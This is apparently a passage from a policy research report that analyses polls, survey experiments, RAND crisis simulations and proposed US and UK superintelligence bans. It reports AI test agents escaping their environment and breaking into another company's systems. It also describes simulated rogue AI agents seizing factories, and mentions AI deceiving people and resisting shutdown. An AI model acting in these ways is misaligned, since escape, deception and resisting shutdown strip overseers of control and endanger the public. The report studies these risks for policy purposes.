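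It is less clear whether more people now think AI is developing too fast. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% thought so. In 2026, YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* put the figure at 65% around the start of June. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports 64% from a late September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research center. These figures suggest a rise of about 15 points, but Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports another September poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. Polls taken within a few months of each other therefore differ by almost as much as the apparent rise over three years.

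People can want AI to slow down without being pessimistic about it. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March and found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast, but 44% were optimistic about its future and 41% were pessimistic. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults, 46% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create AI.

### Party, age, education and use of AI

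Superintelligence has so far not divided the parties, although Hugo de Garis expected it to. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they control it. The parties differ more about AI in general. In the AP-NORC survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was developing too fast. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found a gap of the same size in June and July, when 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought there was too little regulation of AI. The Republican figure was up from 53% in the winter, so the gap was not widening. Republicans are also keener to compete with China, while Democrats are keener to limit environmental damage.

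Neither party has a clear advantage on AI, although some polls show the Democrats ahead. When Fox News (2026) asked in April which party would handle AI better, 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. In late September, Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only if voters volunteered it, and the Democrats led by 42% to 29%. AP-NORC offered "neither" as an answer in the same month, and 39% chose it, which suggests that many voters have not yet chosen a side. Another 23% trusted the Democrats more, and 21% the Republicans.

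Polls conflict on whether younger or older people worry more about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and older. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that people under 30 were more worried about the speed of development than people over 60. In Annenberg's June and July figures, 74% of people under 30 and 70% of those 65 and over said there was "too little" regulation, a gap too small to be meaningful in groups of that size. Young people may be more excited by the technology while also wanting it to slow down, but differences between the samples could also explain the conflict.

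Education makes little difference. Blue Rose found that white voters with and without a college degree were both almost evenly split between optimism and pessimism. Heavy users of AI are somewhat less worried than others, but most still want more regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63% of heavy users said there was too little regulation, compared with 71% of people who did not use AI.

In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 72% of respondents who scored high on a test of what AI can already do opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored low. The test counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Anyone who already feared AI would tend to get those questions right, so the test partly measured worry, and the gap doesn't by itself show that knowing more about AI makes people more cautious.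 People who described themselves as experts or used AI every day were unusually likely to favor unrestricted development, and 52% of those who worked in AI favored it.

### Britain, China and the rest of the world

British opinion looks similar to American opinion. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence. About 60% favored banning AI smarter than humans, and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. The limits of campaign polling apply here too, especially since YouGov didn't offer respondents a choice between a ban and strict standards.

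Outside the richer English-speaking countries, most available figures are about AI products, and they are more positive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and services rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, though anxiety also rose. In the 2024 survey, by the polling company Ipsos, the share was 83% in China and 39% in the United States.

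The difference is too large to dismiss, but the figures don't compare views on superintelligence. Someone may like a translation app and still not want a machine that outperforms every human strategist. The Chinese sample was also more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and people in an authoritarian state may hesitate to criticize a technology that the government promotes. At most, the figures suggest that Chinese leaders face less public hostility to AI than American politicians do.

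### How much voters care

In the most widely reported poll on AI and elections, 71% of voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) is a national survey of registered voters, released on 29 September, five weeks before the midterm elections. The figure concerns AI guardrails in general, which could mean anything from child safety rules to limits on the strongest systems. It also does not show how many voters would change their vote over the issue.

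Polling suggests that few voters who think AI is likely to make humanity extinct treat it as a top issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, taken between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves only about 2% who did both. Most of the 6% must therefore have had other reasons for naming AI.

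How much an issue seems to matter to voters, compared with other issues, depends heavily on how pollsters measure it. AI looks far more important when pollsters ask about it alone than when voters can choose only two issues and it competes with prices, immigration and health care. *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* (Harbath) describes a poll in which 81% thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. In May 2026, nearly 8 in 10 voters told Fox News that federal action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026).

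The two-issue question is a better guide to votes, because an election also makes people choose between issues. The other questions are a better guide to how voters might react if an incident or mass layoffs forced the subject on them. For now, a politician can ignore superintelligence without losing many votes, and can probably also restrict it without losing many. Because few voters treat it as a priority, politicians, companies and officials have more room to pursue what they want for their own reasons.

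### Whether people fear losing power

Pollsters have asked a good deal about the power of AI companies, but much less about whether people expect to lose their own influence over the government. The closest questions are in Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, in which people rated six risks as reasons not to develop superhuman AI. Possible human extinction was a good reason for 66% of respondents, as was AI becoming impossible to control. Slightly fewer (65%) said the same about power becoming concentrated in whoever creates the technology, and about AI replacing human decision-making. For AI that only equals human experts, 63% thought a massive concentration of wealth and power was a good reason not to build it, and 61% thought mass unemployment was.

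On these figures, people take the danger to the distribution of power as seriously as extinction or unemployment. But the scores are so close together that people may not have weighed each danger separately, and may instead have expressed a general dislike of the technology in all six answers. Another problem is that 23% called extinction a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some of them may have believed that, but others probably meant only that extinction would be bad. The survey shows that most people accept the argument about power when they hear it, but it is poor evidence that this argument is what worries them.

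A YouGov poll from March 2025, which the Future of Life Institute cites, found a much larger difference. About 74% of respondents were concerned that AI would concentrate power in technology companies, but only 37% were concerned that it could end the human race. By September 2026, 73% of Quinnipiac's respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Fear of extinction may have grown, but people can be "somewhat concerned" about a threat without expecting humanity to end, as the 27% in The Argument's poll suggests.

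Quinnipiac found in September that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In its March survey, only 5% thought the people and organizations leading AI development represented their interests, according to OODA Loop's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*. When the September survey asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Those humans could include criminals or foreign governments as well as company executives, so the answer only partly reflects concern about people with power at home.

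Concern about jobs is at least as prominent. In March, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In a separate Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey that winter, 41% of employed people worried about losing their own job or working hours to AI. In the AP-NORC survey, about 8 in 10 said protecting workers should be a high priority for the government, almost the same share as for keeping AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China, which politicians often cite as a reason not to slow down. These results are consistent with Anton Leicht's prediction that the first large public reaction to AI would be about work.

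Although people fear companies' power, they seem comfortable with official control of AI as long as neither political party has it to itself. In the 2025 survey, people most wanted international scientific organizations to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, followed by national regulators, independent scientific bodies and then AI companies. The AI Policy Institute found that 62% preferred safety standards led by the government and 24% preferred standards led by companies. Harvard and Harris pollsters found 74% in favor of regulation by a bipartisan government agency, according to MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026).

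Polls show some support for access restrictions, but pollsters have mainly asked about the easy cases. In June, 65% of respondents preferred a required government review of the most capable models before release, and 22% preferred a voluntary one. Among Republicans, 72% supported export controls to keep AI from adversaries, as did 61% of Democrats. A harder question, whether the US government should be able to use a system that it forbids its citizens to use, would reveal more about how people see the threat to their own power.

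Some people would like AI to take power from politicians. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of young voters say they'd give AI government power* (2025) found that 41% of likely voters aged 18 to 39 supported a proposal to remove most lawmakers' power and let an advanced AI system control the majority of public policy decisions, while 49% opposed it. Of everyone surveyed, 21% were strongly in favor. Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,496 people between 31 October and 2 November 2025 with the Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank.

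The support is probably shallow, because nobody was really offering to replace Congress and respondents could express contempt for politicians without consequences. It is still a problem for legislators who see superintelligence as a threat to their positions. Some voters may be willing to help them stop it to protect jobs or human control, but many younger voters would not see the loss of the legislators themselves as a reason to stop it.

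## Experiments and crisis simulations

Researchers use survey experiments to study what would change people's minds about superintelligence, and simulations to study what officials would do in a crisis. Polls don't show either, since they only record what people think of superintelligence once a pollster has described it. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide people into groups, give each group a different text and ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups are random, a clear difference in their answers is probably due to the text. In a crisis simulation, officials and experts play members of a government that faces very advanced AI.

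The experiments tend to test related subjects, such as extinction, unemployment and AI in public offices, so they bear on superintelligence only indirectly.

### Warnings of extinction

O'Shaughnessy feared that alarm about superintelligence would distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024. The experiments involved 10,800 people, all but 1,500 of them American. One group read five news headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another group read about the harm AI does now, a third read about its benefits, and a fourth read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

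The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. It rose slightly in the first experiment. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as O'Shaughnessy would expect. But that result narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

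So the headlines do not seem to distract individual readers, but O'Shaughnessy's examples were mostly about governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show how talk of extinction affects funding and regulators' attention. Legislatures have limited time, so a second danger could draw their attention away from the first even if individual readers can worry about both.

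A quarter of a point is also a small change for people who have just read five alarming headlines. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not mobilized the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that messages about nearer dangers, such as unemployment and damage to mental health, raise more concern. This is consistent with the poll in which a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not treat AI as a top issue.

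### Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

If people ignore superintelligence because it seems far away, an early date should make them take it more seriously. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A fourth group read no forecast.

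An earlier forecast date did not generally make people more worried about losing jobs or more supportive of job retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Together, the three forecasts slightly raised concern about unemployment but did not change policy preferences. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry on its own. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) suggests that people may have found the 2060 date more believable than the earlier ones.

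That explanation matters because the same early forecast might persuade more people now that 2026 has come and AI systems do much more than they did at the time of the survey. The experiment also provides little evidence for or against Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that a warning shot would move governments to act, since a paragraph about experts is a much weaker signal than an attack on a power grid. It does suggest that researchers who announce ever earlier dates shouldn't expect the public to demand new laws in response.

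In November 2023, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians for *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (2026). They told a randomly chosen group how AI might benefit different kinds of workers, but this barely changed what people expected AI to do to the economy. About 38% expected it to replace workers' skills, lower wages and make products worse, with only companies gaining. Another 34% expected it to make workers better at their jobs and to benefit companies and consumers in at least some ways. The rest expected little change or did not know.

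Borwein and colleagues think politicians could exploit these beliefs, as populists exploited anger about foreign trade. In the United States, the pessimists were more likely than the optimists to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020, and they were more supportive of taxing AI and restricting immigration. But by September 2026, Democrats were clearly more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too fast. Either the parties' voters have changed since 2023, or the people worried about wages are different from those worried about speed. In both cases, a politician who wanted to lead a movement against AI could find supporters in either party.

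### Jobs and trust in democracy

Fear for jobs may also weaken people's trust in democracy. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, ran an experiment with 1,202 people in Britain and repeated it with 1,200 in the United States. Some participants were shown a future in which AI replaced human workers, and others one in which it created jobs. The first group reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and was less willing to take part in politics about AI's development.

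The experiments compared a gloomy future with a hopeful one, so part of the difference may come from hope raising trust. The same pattern appeared in a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries, where those who thought AI replaced jobs were less satisfied with democracy. The survey alone could not establish the cause, because unhappy people may be pessimistic about both AI and politics. The experiments largely rule out that explanation for their own results, but the researchers told the University of Vienna that they had not studied the psychological mechanism.

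Anton Leicht expects office workers who lose their jobs to make loud demands on politicians. This study suggests that people would instead blame the political system and withdraw from it. If they did withdraw, AI companies and officials would face less pressure just as workers had more to lose. But losing a job is very different from reading about job losses, and someone with rent to pay may become more active.

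### Loss of control over the government

A study of ordinary public services comes close to the argument about gradual disempowerment. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had 1,198 people in Britain read about tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. For each service, chance determined whether a person read that humans did the work, that AI did it with clear benefits, or that AI did it with the same benefits and one serious drawback. There were three possible drawbacks:

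- The government would come to depend on AI and lose the human capacity to do the work.
- People might be unable to challenge the AI's decisions effectively.
- Nobody could see clearly how the AI reached its decisions.

Reading only about the benefits raised people's average trust in the government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also strengthened their feeling that they were losing control of government decisions, from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a seven-point scale. Adding the warning about dependence raised that feeling to 5.43, and the other two warnings had almost the same effect. All three warnings also lowered trust below the level for human officials, and roughly two-thirds of the people who read them wanted the state to use less AI.

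Wuttke and colleagues use "failure by success" to describe the danger that a government wins approval by using AI for routine work, expands its use, and then loses approval once people notice what they have given up. This danger complicates Samuel Hammond's advice that governments should adopt AI quickly to keep up, because they could lose public support by doing so.

The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers asked people whether the country was losing control just after they had spent at least 30 seconds on a page about lost control, without seeing a counterargument. Like the polls, the answers show that people accept the argument when they read it, but not how they would feel after years of faster tax refunds. The experiment also concerned routine work, not superintelligence or a government that uses a system it denies to its citizens.

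### Officials in a simulated crisis

RAND runs two-hour exercises called "Day After AGI". Ten to sixteen people usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. An expert briefs them on a near-future crisis, and a facilitator leads their discussion of what to recommend. An expert then tells them about a further development, usually for the worse, and they discuss the crisis again. Girven, who works on the exercises, counted 52 sessions with nine different scenarios in one year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

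Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, also co-hosted a full-day crisis exercise in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. So at least some officials are thinking about such crises in advance, which one would not expect from Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of general inaction.

The scenario closest to a race for superintelligence is "Two Moonshots", which Predd, Chessen and Smith ran six times (*Infinite Potential*, 2025). The players first learned that the Chinese Communist Party was starting a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had reached what it considered AGI and asked the government for support.

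Players often wanted to help American companies with investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving them access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Players who thought that whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage wanted to act more aggressively, even if that meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

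RAND's takeaways from these sessions include no proposal to nationalize the company and no concern that it might become more powerful than the government. Aschenbrenner and 80,000 Hours both think a company in that position could threaten the state. This threat may be missing from the takeaways because RAND asked the players what the crisis meant for national security, which directs attention abroad, and because the company had come to them for help.

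Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in a second *Infinite Potential* report, describe "Robot Insurgency," a scenario in which AI itself is the attacker. They ran it four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts, mostly from RAND or similar organizations. Only the fourth session consisted entirely of officials.

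In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they suspected. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If an AI had acted alone, they wanted China's immediate help to stop it from spreading. They could not do both, so many of them asked for better ways to trace an attack quickly.

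In the second half, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading through computer systems around the world and taking over factories. All four groups then wanted to cooperate with China, shut down infected machines and counterattack. Their proposed counterattacks ranged from cutting off a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. They doubted the government could carry out a large shutdown, partly because private companies own most of the systems and understand them better.

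Two groups also discussed the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, as a kind of civil defense. Others objected that crowds would wreck equipment the country needed. Hugo de Garis had imagined people burning down robot factories in defiance of the companies and their allies, whereas a few players considered asking the public to do something similar.

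The report includes no plan from any player for halting AI development, even though AI was attacking the country in the simulation. In every group, at least some players wanted a plan for continuing to develop AI during the attack so that the country could use it for defense. That response makes sense in an emergency, but it shows how a warning shot could speed up AI development instead of stopping it.

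In a third scenario, the "Viral Uplift" exercise, the players' proposals included monitoring proliferation and improving surveillance for biological threats (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). Monitoring proliferation is nearer to an access restriction, because a government has to know who has a dangerous technology before it can limit who uses it.

RAND designed these sessions to collect ideas, so Smith and colleagues record how many groups raised a subject, but not how often players chose to pause, race, nationalize or restrict access. The players worked from options that RAND had prepared, and RAND changed the scenario slightly between sessions. It also deliberately emphasized loss of control and invited some policymakers who were already interested in AI. Four sessions with such players can show which ideas occur to informed people under time pressure, but not what a cabinet would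 do.

The exercises are an especially poor test of how fear of losing power affects decisions, because the players had no power to lose. A real secretary of defense who recommends shutting down factories may have to resign, and a real president has to think about the next election. Real officials would also face lobbying from the companies involved. Cooperation with China was probably easier to recommend in an exercise where the briefing left no doubt about who was responsible.

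In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, participants act for the United States, China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Because the game simulates an AI race, any competition between players is partly a result of its design, but the game can still show how governments and companies might bargain with each other.

### The AI 2027 scenario

"AI 2027", a story the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, drew partly on tabletop exercises. In the story, a whistleblower reveals in October 2027 that the leading American company has an AI system it may not be able to control. The public is furious, and the government puts officials on a committee that oversees the company. The story has two endings. In one, the committee keeps racing China and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the committee slows down, the government helps the company take over its rivals' computing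 power, and humanity survives, but the committee holds great power.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) interprets the scenario as claiming that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. This reading overlooks the second ending, in which the main political danger is the concentration of power. In both endings, public anger gets officials a role at the company but doesn't stop the project.

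This scenario is a projection, so it is evidence of what well-informed people found plausible in 2025, not of how anyone will behave. Most of its political events are still in the future. The political reaction has started earlier than in the scenario, where a leak in late 2027 sets off the crisis. By September 2026, members of Congress had proposed banning superintelligence altogether, without any such leak.

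## Legislators, parties and campaigns

In the summer of 2025, the few American legislators who talked about superintelligence mostly wanted to understand it better. By September 2026, members of the US Congress and the British Parliament had proposed bills to ban it. Neither government supports a ban, so neither bill is likely to become law. The bills are still evidence of which dangers move legislators to act, and whether losing their own power is one of them.

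### From warnings to bills

American politicians gave vivid warnings about superintelligence long before any of them proposed banning it. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, collects examples from summer 2025. One politician called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats of the time. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative, opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, saying she would not vote for "the development of skynet", the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, said that very knowledgeable people worried about losing control of AI. The page was written by advocates who want officials to be alarmed and chose their examples accordingly, yet none of the statements from that summer includes a call to ban superintelligence.

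In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, proposed compulsory federal tests for the most powerful AI systems. Under his bill, summarized in LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Department of Energy would run the tests, and developers who did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to prepare options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization, the kind of state takeover Nick Bostrom had predicted. Hawley introduced the bill about a year before any colleague proposed a ban.

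The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence the following month. The signatories wanted superintelligence prohibited until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be safe and strong public support for building it. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that he signed it along with the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and more than 800 other prominent people.

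In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to building AI data centers. A draft of the bill (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes the statement's call for a prohibition. Gizmodo reported that the halt would last until Congress required government approval of new AI systems, protected workers and electricity customers, and shared the economic gains with the public. According to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*, Democrats rejected the proposal because they feared falling behind China.

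In Britain, one campaign group, ControlAI, did much of the lobbying of legislators on superintelligence. It had briefed more than 150 lawmakers by February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI*, and more than 100 parliamentarians had signed its *Campaign Statement*. The signatories agreed that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but they asked only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which need not mean a ban.

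The subject reached the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper house, in January 2026. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, called the arrival of superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates. Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked the government about an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its help. Lord Leong answered for the government on 3 February that there was "considerable debate" about superintelligence, that some experts expected AI to surpass humans by 2030, and that the AI Security Institute helped ministers assess the risk (Hansard, 2026). On Eliezer Yudkowsky's view, one would expect an official to answer this way, mentioning disagreement among experts and announcing no new limit.

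In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, called this an "early warning shot" in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* and promised a bill to ban superintelligence. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, also cited the incident when they announced their own bill on 3 September in a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

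Legislators proposed two bans within about two months of a warning shot, as Leopold Aschenbrenner's view would suggest. But the sponsors were already campaigning before the incident. ControlAI had drafted the British bill by May, and Sobel had proposed a "kill switch" amendment that would let the government shut down dangerous AI. More than ten MPs supported the amendment, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The incident clearly helped people who already wanted limits on AI, but there is less evidence that it changed any legislator's mind.

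### What the bills would ban

The American details in the table come from Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The British ones come from ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Sobel's bill has the same definition, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

| | American bill | British bill |
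|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Bernie Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | Alex Sobel (Labour) |
| Definition of superintelligence | AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive ability across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so; also AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | AI that can seriously damage national security because it could neutralize, displace, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police |
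| What it would forbid | Developing or deploying superintelligence; for a time, developing any advanced AI | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence; also automating AI research |
| Penalties for people | Up to 20 years in prison | Up to life in prison |
| Penalties for companies | The "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution | A fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
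| Status | Unveiled 23 September 2026, with little chance in a Republican Congress | Introduced 8 September 2026; second reading set for 13 November; the government opposes it |

The American definition covers much more than superintelligence, because it includes AI that only matches people. Walker (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If he was right, the bill would ban a product already on sale, and a new federal agency would have to supervise its destruction.

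The American bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. Chatbots can already deceive people, so the bill, read strictly, would outlaw many of them. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and hopes AI will lead to medical breakthroughs. The bill's reach would depend largely on how the new Department of Artificial Intelligence interpreted it.

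The British definition depends only on what a system could do to the state and doesn't mention intelligence. An AI that always obeyed its owner would still be illegal if it could overpower the police or the army. The bill would therefore apply to a company planning a coup as well as to a machine that escaped control.

ControlAI's draft is also meant to stop developers well before they reach superintelligence. It lists four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A developer who materially improved one of these skills in an AI system could be guilty of recklessly helping to create superintelligence, even if nobody intended to build it. A court judging recklessness would have to consider any extra precautions the developer had taken to prevent superintelligence. But someone who deliberately worked toward it could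 not use good intentions or a company's own safety rules as a defense. Companies that supply large amounts of computing power would have to keep a register of their customers and report any suspected offense.

The bans in the British draft also bind the Crown, so a government that wanted to keep superintelligence for itself could not legally build it. The American summary forbids any "person or entity" from building superintelligence but does not mention the armed forces or intelligence agencies, so it is less clear that a secret government project would be illegal.

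### The reasons sponsors give

Sponsors mostly argue that humans could lose control of superintelligence. Sobel told the Commons that it would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". Browne, who spent much of his career on nuclear weapons, writes that a bomb cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist shutdown. Sanders fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, supports Sanders's bill because he thinks an "existential catastrophe for humanity" is the most likely outcome of current development, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

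Jobs were more prominent earlier in the year. In a Senate speech on 25 February, Sanders warned that AI put nearly 100 million jobs at risk (Gairola, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Targets Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg In Senate Speech*). The data center bill in March would have kept the halt in place until Congress acted to prevent job losses. Sanders's summary of the superintelligence ban does not mention employment, although most Americans want the government to make protecting workers a high priority. Taxing automation or supporting displaced workers would do little about a machine that nobody could control, but politicians can use these measures to protect jobs, so a permanent ban may be too strong a remedy for unemployment.

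Sanders also objects to the power of a few companies. He says the future of humanity cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". He had made this complaint about AI before he proposed the ban. In June he introduced a bill for a public wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from his office, he said billionaires seeking "power and profit" must not decide the future of AI.

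The argument that oligarchs will use superintelligence to rule assumes that they can control it, which conflicts with the argument that nobody can. If the oligarchs can control it, Congress could respond by regulating, breaking up or nationalizing their companies. Someone unsure whether superintelligence can be controlled can reasonably fear both outcomes, but the two fears support different policies. The wealth fund would give the public a stake in the success of AI companies, while the ban would forbid the product those companies are trying to build. A government that depended on the fund's income would also begin to resemble the rentier state that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

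### Whether legislators argue from a threat to themselves

None of the sponsors argues that superintelligence would make Congress or Parliament unnecessary. Sanders comes closest when he warns that AI could endanger democratic institutions, and his bill's definition includes AI that could undermine the US government. His data center bill also quotes a 2023 open letter that said decisions about advanced AI must not go to "unelected tech leaders". This supports the authority of elected officials, though he presents it as the public's right to decide rather than as protection for politicians.

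British supporters talk about the state or humanity as a whole. Sobel wants Britain to "take back control" and be "truly sovereign". Browne says superintelligence would strip every state of its sovereignty. In the debate that Lord Hunt opened, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, borrowed a question from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "how do we maintain power over entities more powerful than us?" Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) shows that he meant smarter-than-human AI in general. Nobody in these examples mentions legislators asking AI systems which laws to pass, or citizens deciding that they no longer need a representative.

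The British draft's definition of superintelligence leaves Parliament off its list of institutions. An AI system would count as superintelligent if it could overpower the police, but not just because it could make Parliament irrelevant. The draft also leaves political persuasion out of its account of manipulation. Persuading people to cause serious harm would count as a dangerous skill, but changing their opinions, or getting them to express opinions that human rights law protects, would not. Free speech is a good reason for that exception, but it means that an AI system would not count as manipulative just because it was extraordinarily good at winning elections.

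Both bills would also move power from companies to the executive, while legislators would gain little. In the United States, developers would submit their plans to a cabinet department and need its approval before releasing a system to the public. That department would answer to the president, currently Donald Trump, whom Sanders opposes on almost everything. In Britain, a minister would decide which further skills and resources to restrict, although Parliament would have to approve some of the decisions. Legislators trying to protect their own institution would probably have kept more of these decisions for themselves.

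This is only moderate evidence about motives, because a politician who asked voters to ban a technology for threatening politicians would invite ridicule, especially when so many younger voters told Rasmussen Reports they would hand most of lawmakers' power to AI. The supporters' backgrounds provide a little more evidence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, signed a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in favor of the British bill. Browne published his case as he was retiring from the Lords. People who have already left high office have less power to lose than the ministers who rejected the bill.

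The division between legislators and governments fits Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that legislators will lose influence before presidents and prime ministers do, and so have more reason to resist. But a simpler explanation is that ordinary MPs and members of Congress can propose a drastic law without having to carry it out or deal with its consequences, as governments must.

### The case against a ban

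The most common objection to an American ban is that China would keep going. Casar has said some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. Both bills direct the government to seek such an agreement, but neither makes the domestic ban depend on one. Sobel admits his bill may not produce an agreement by itself.

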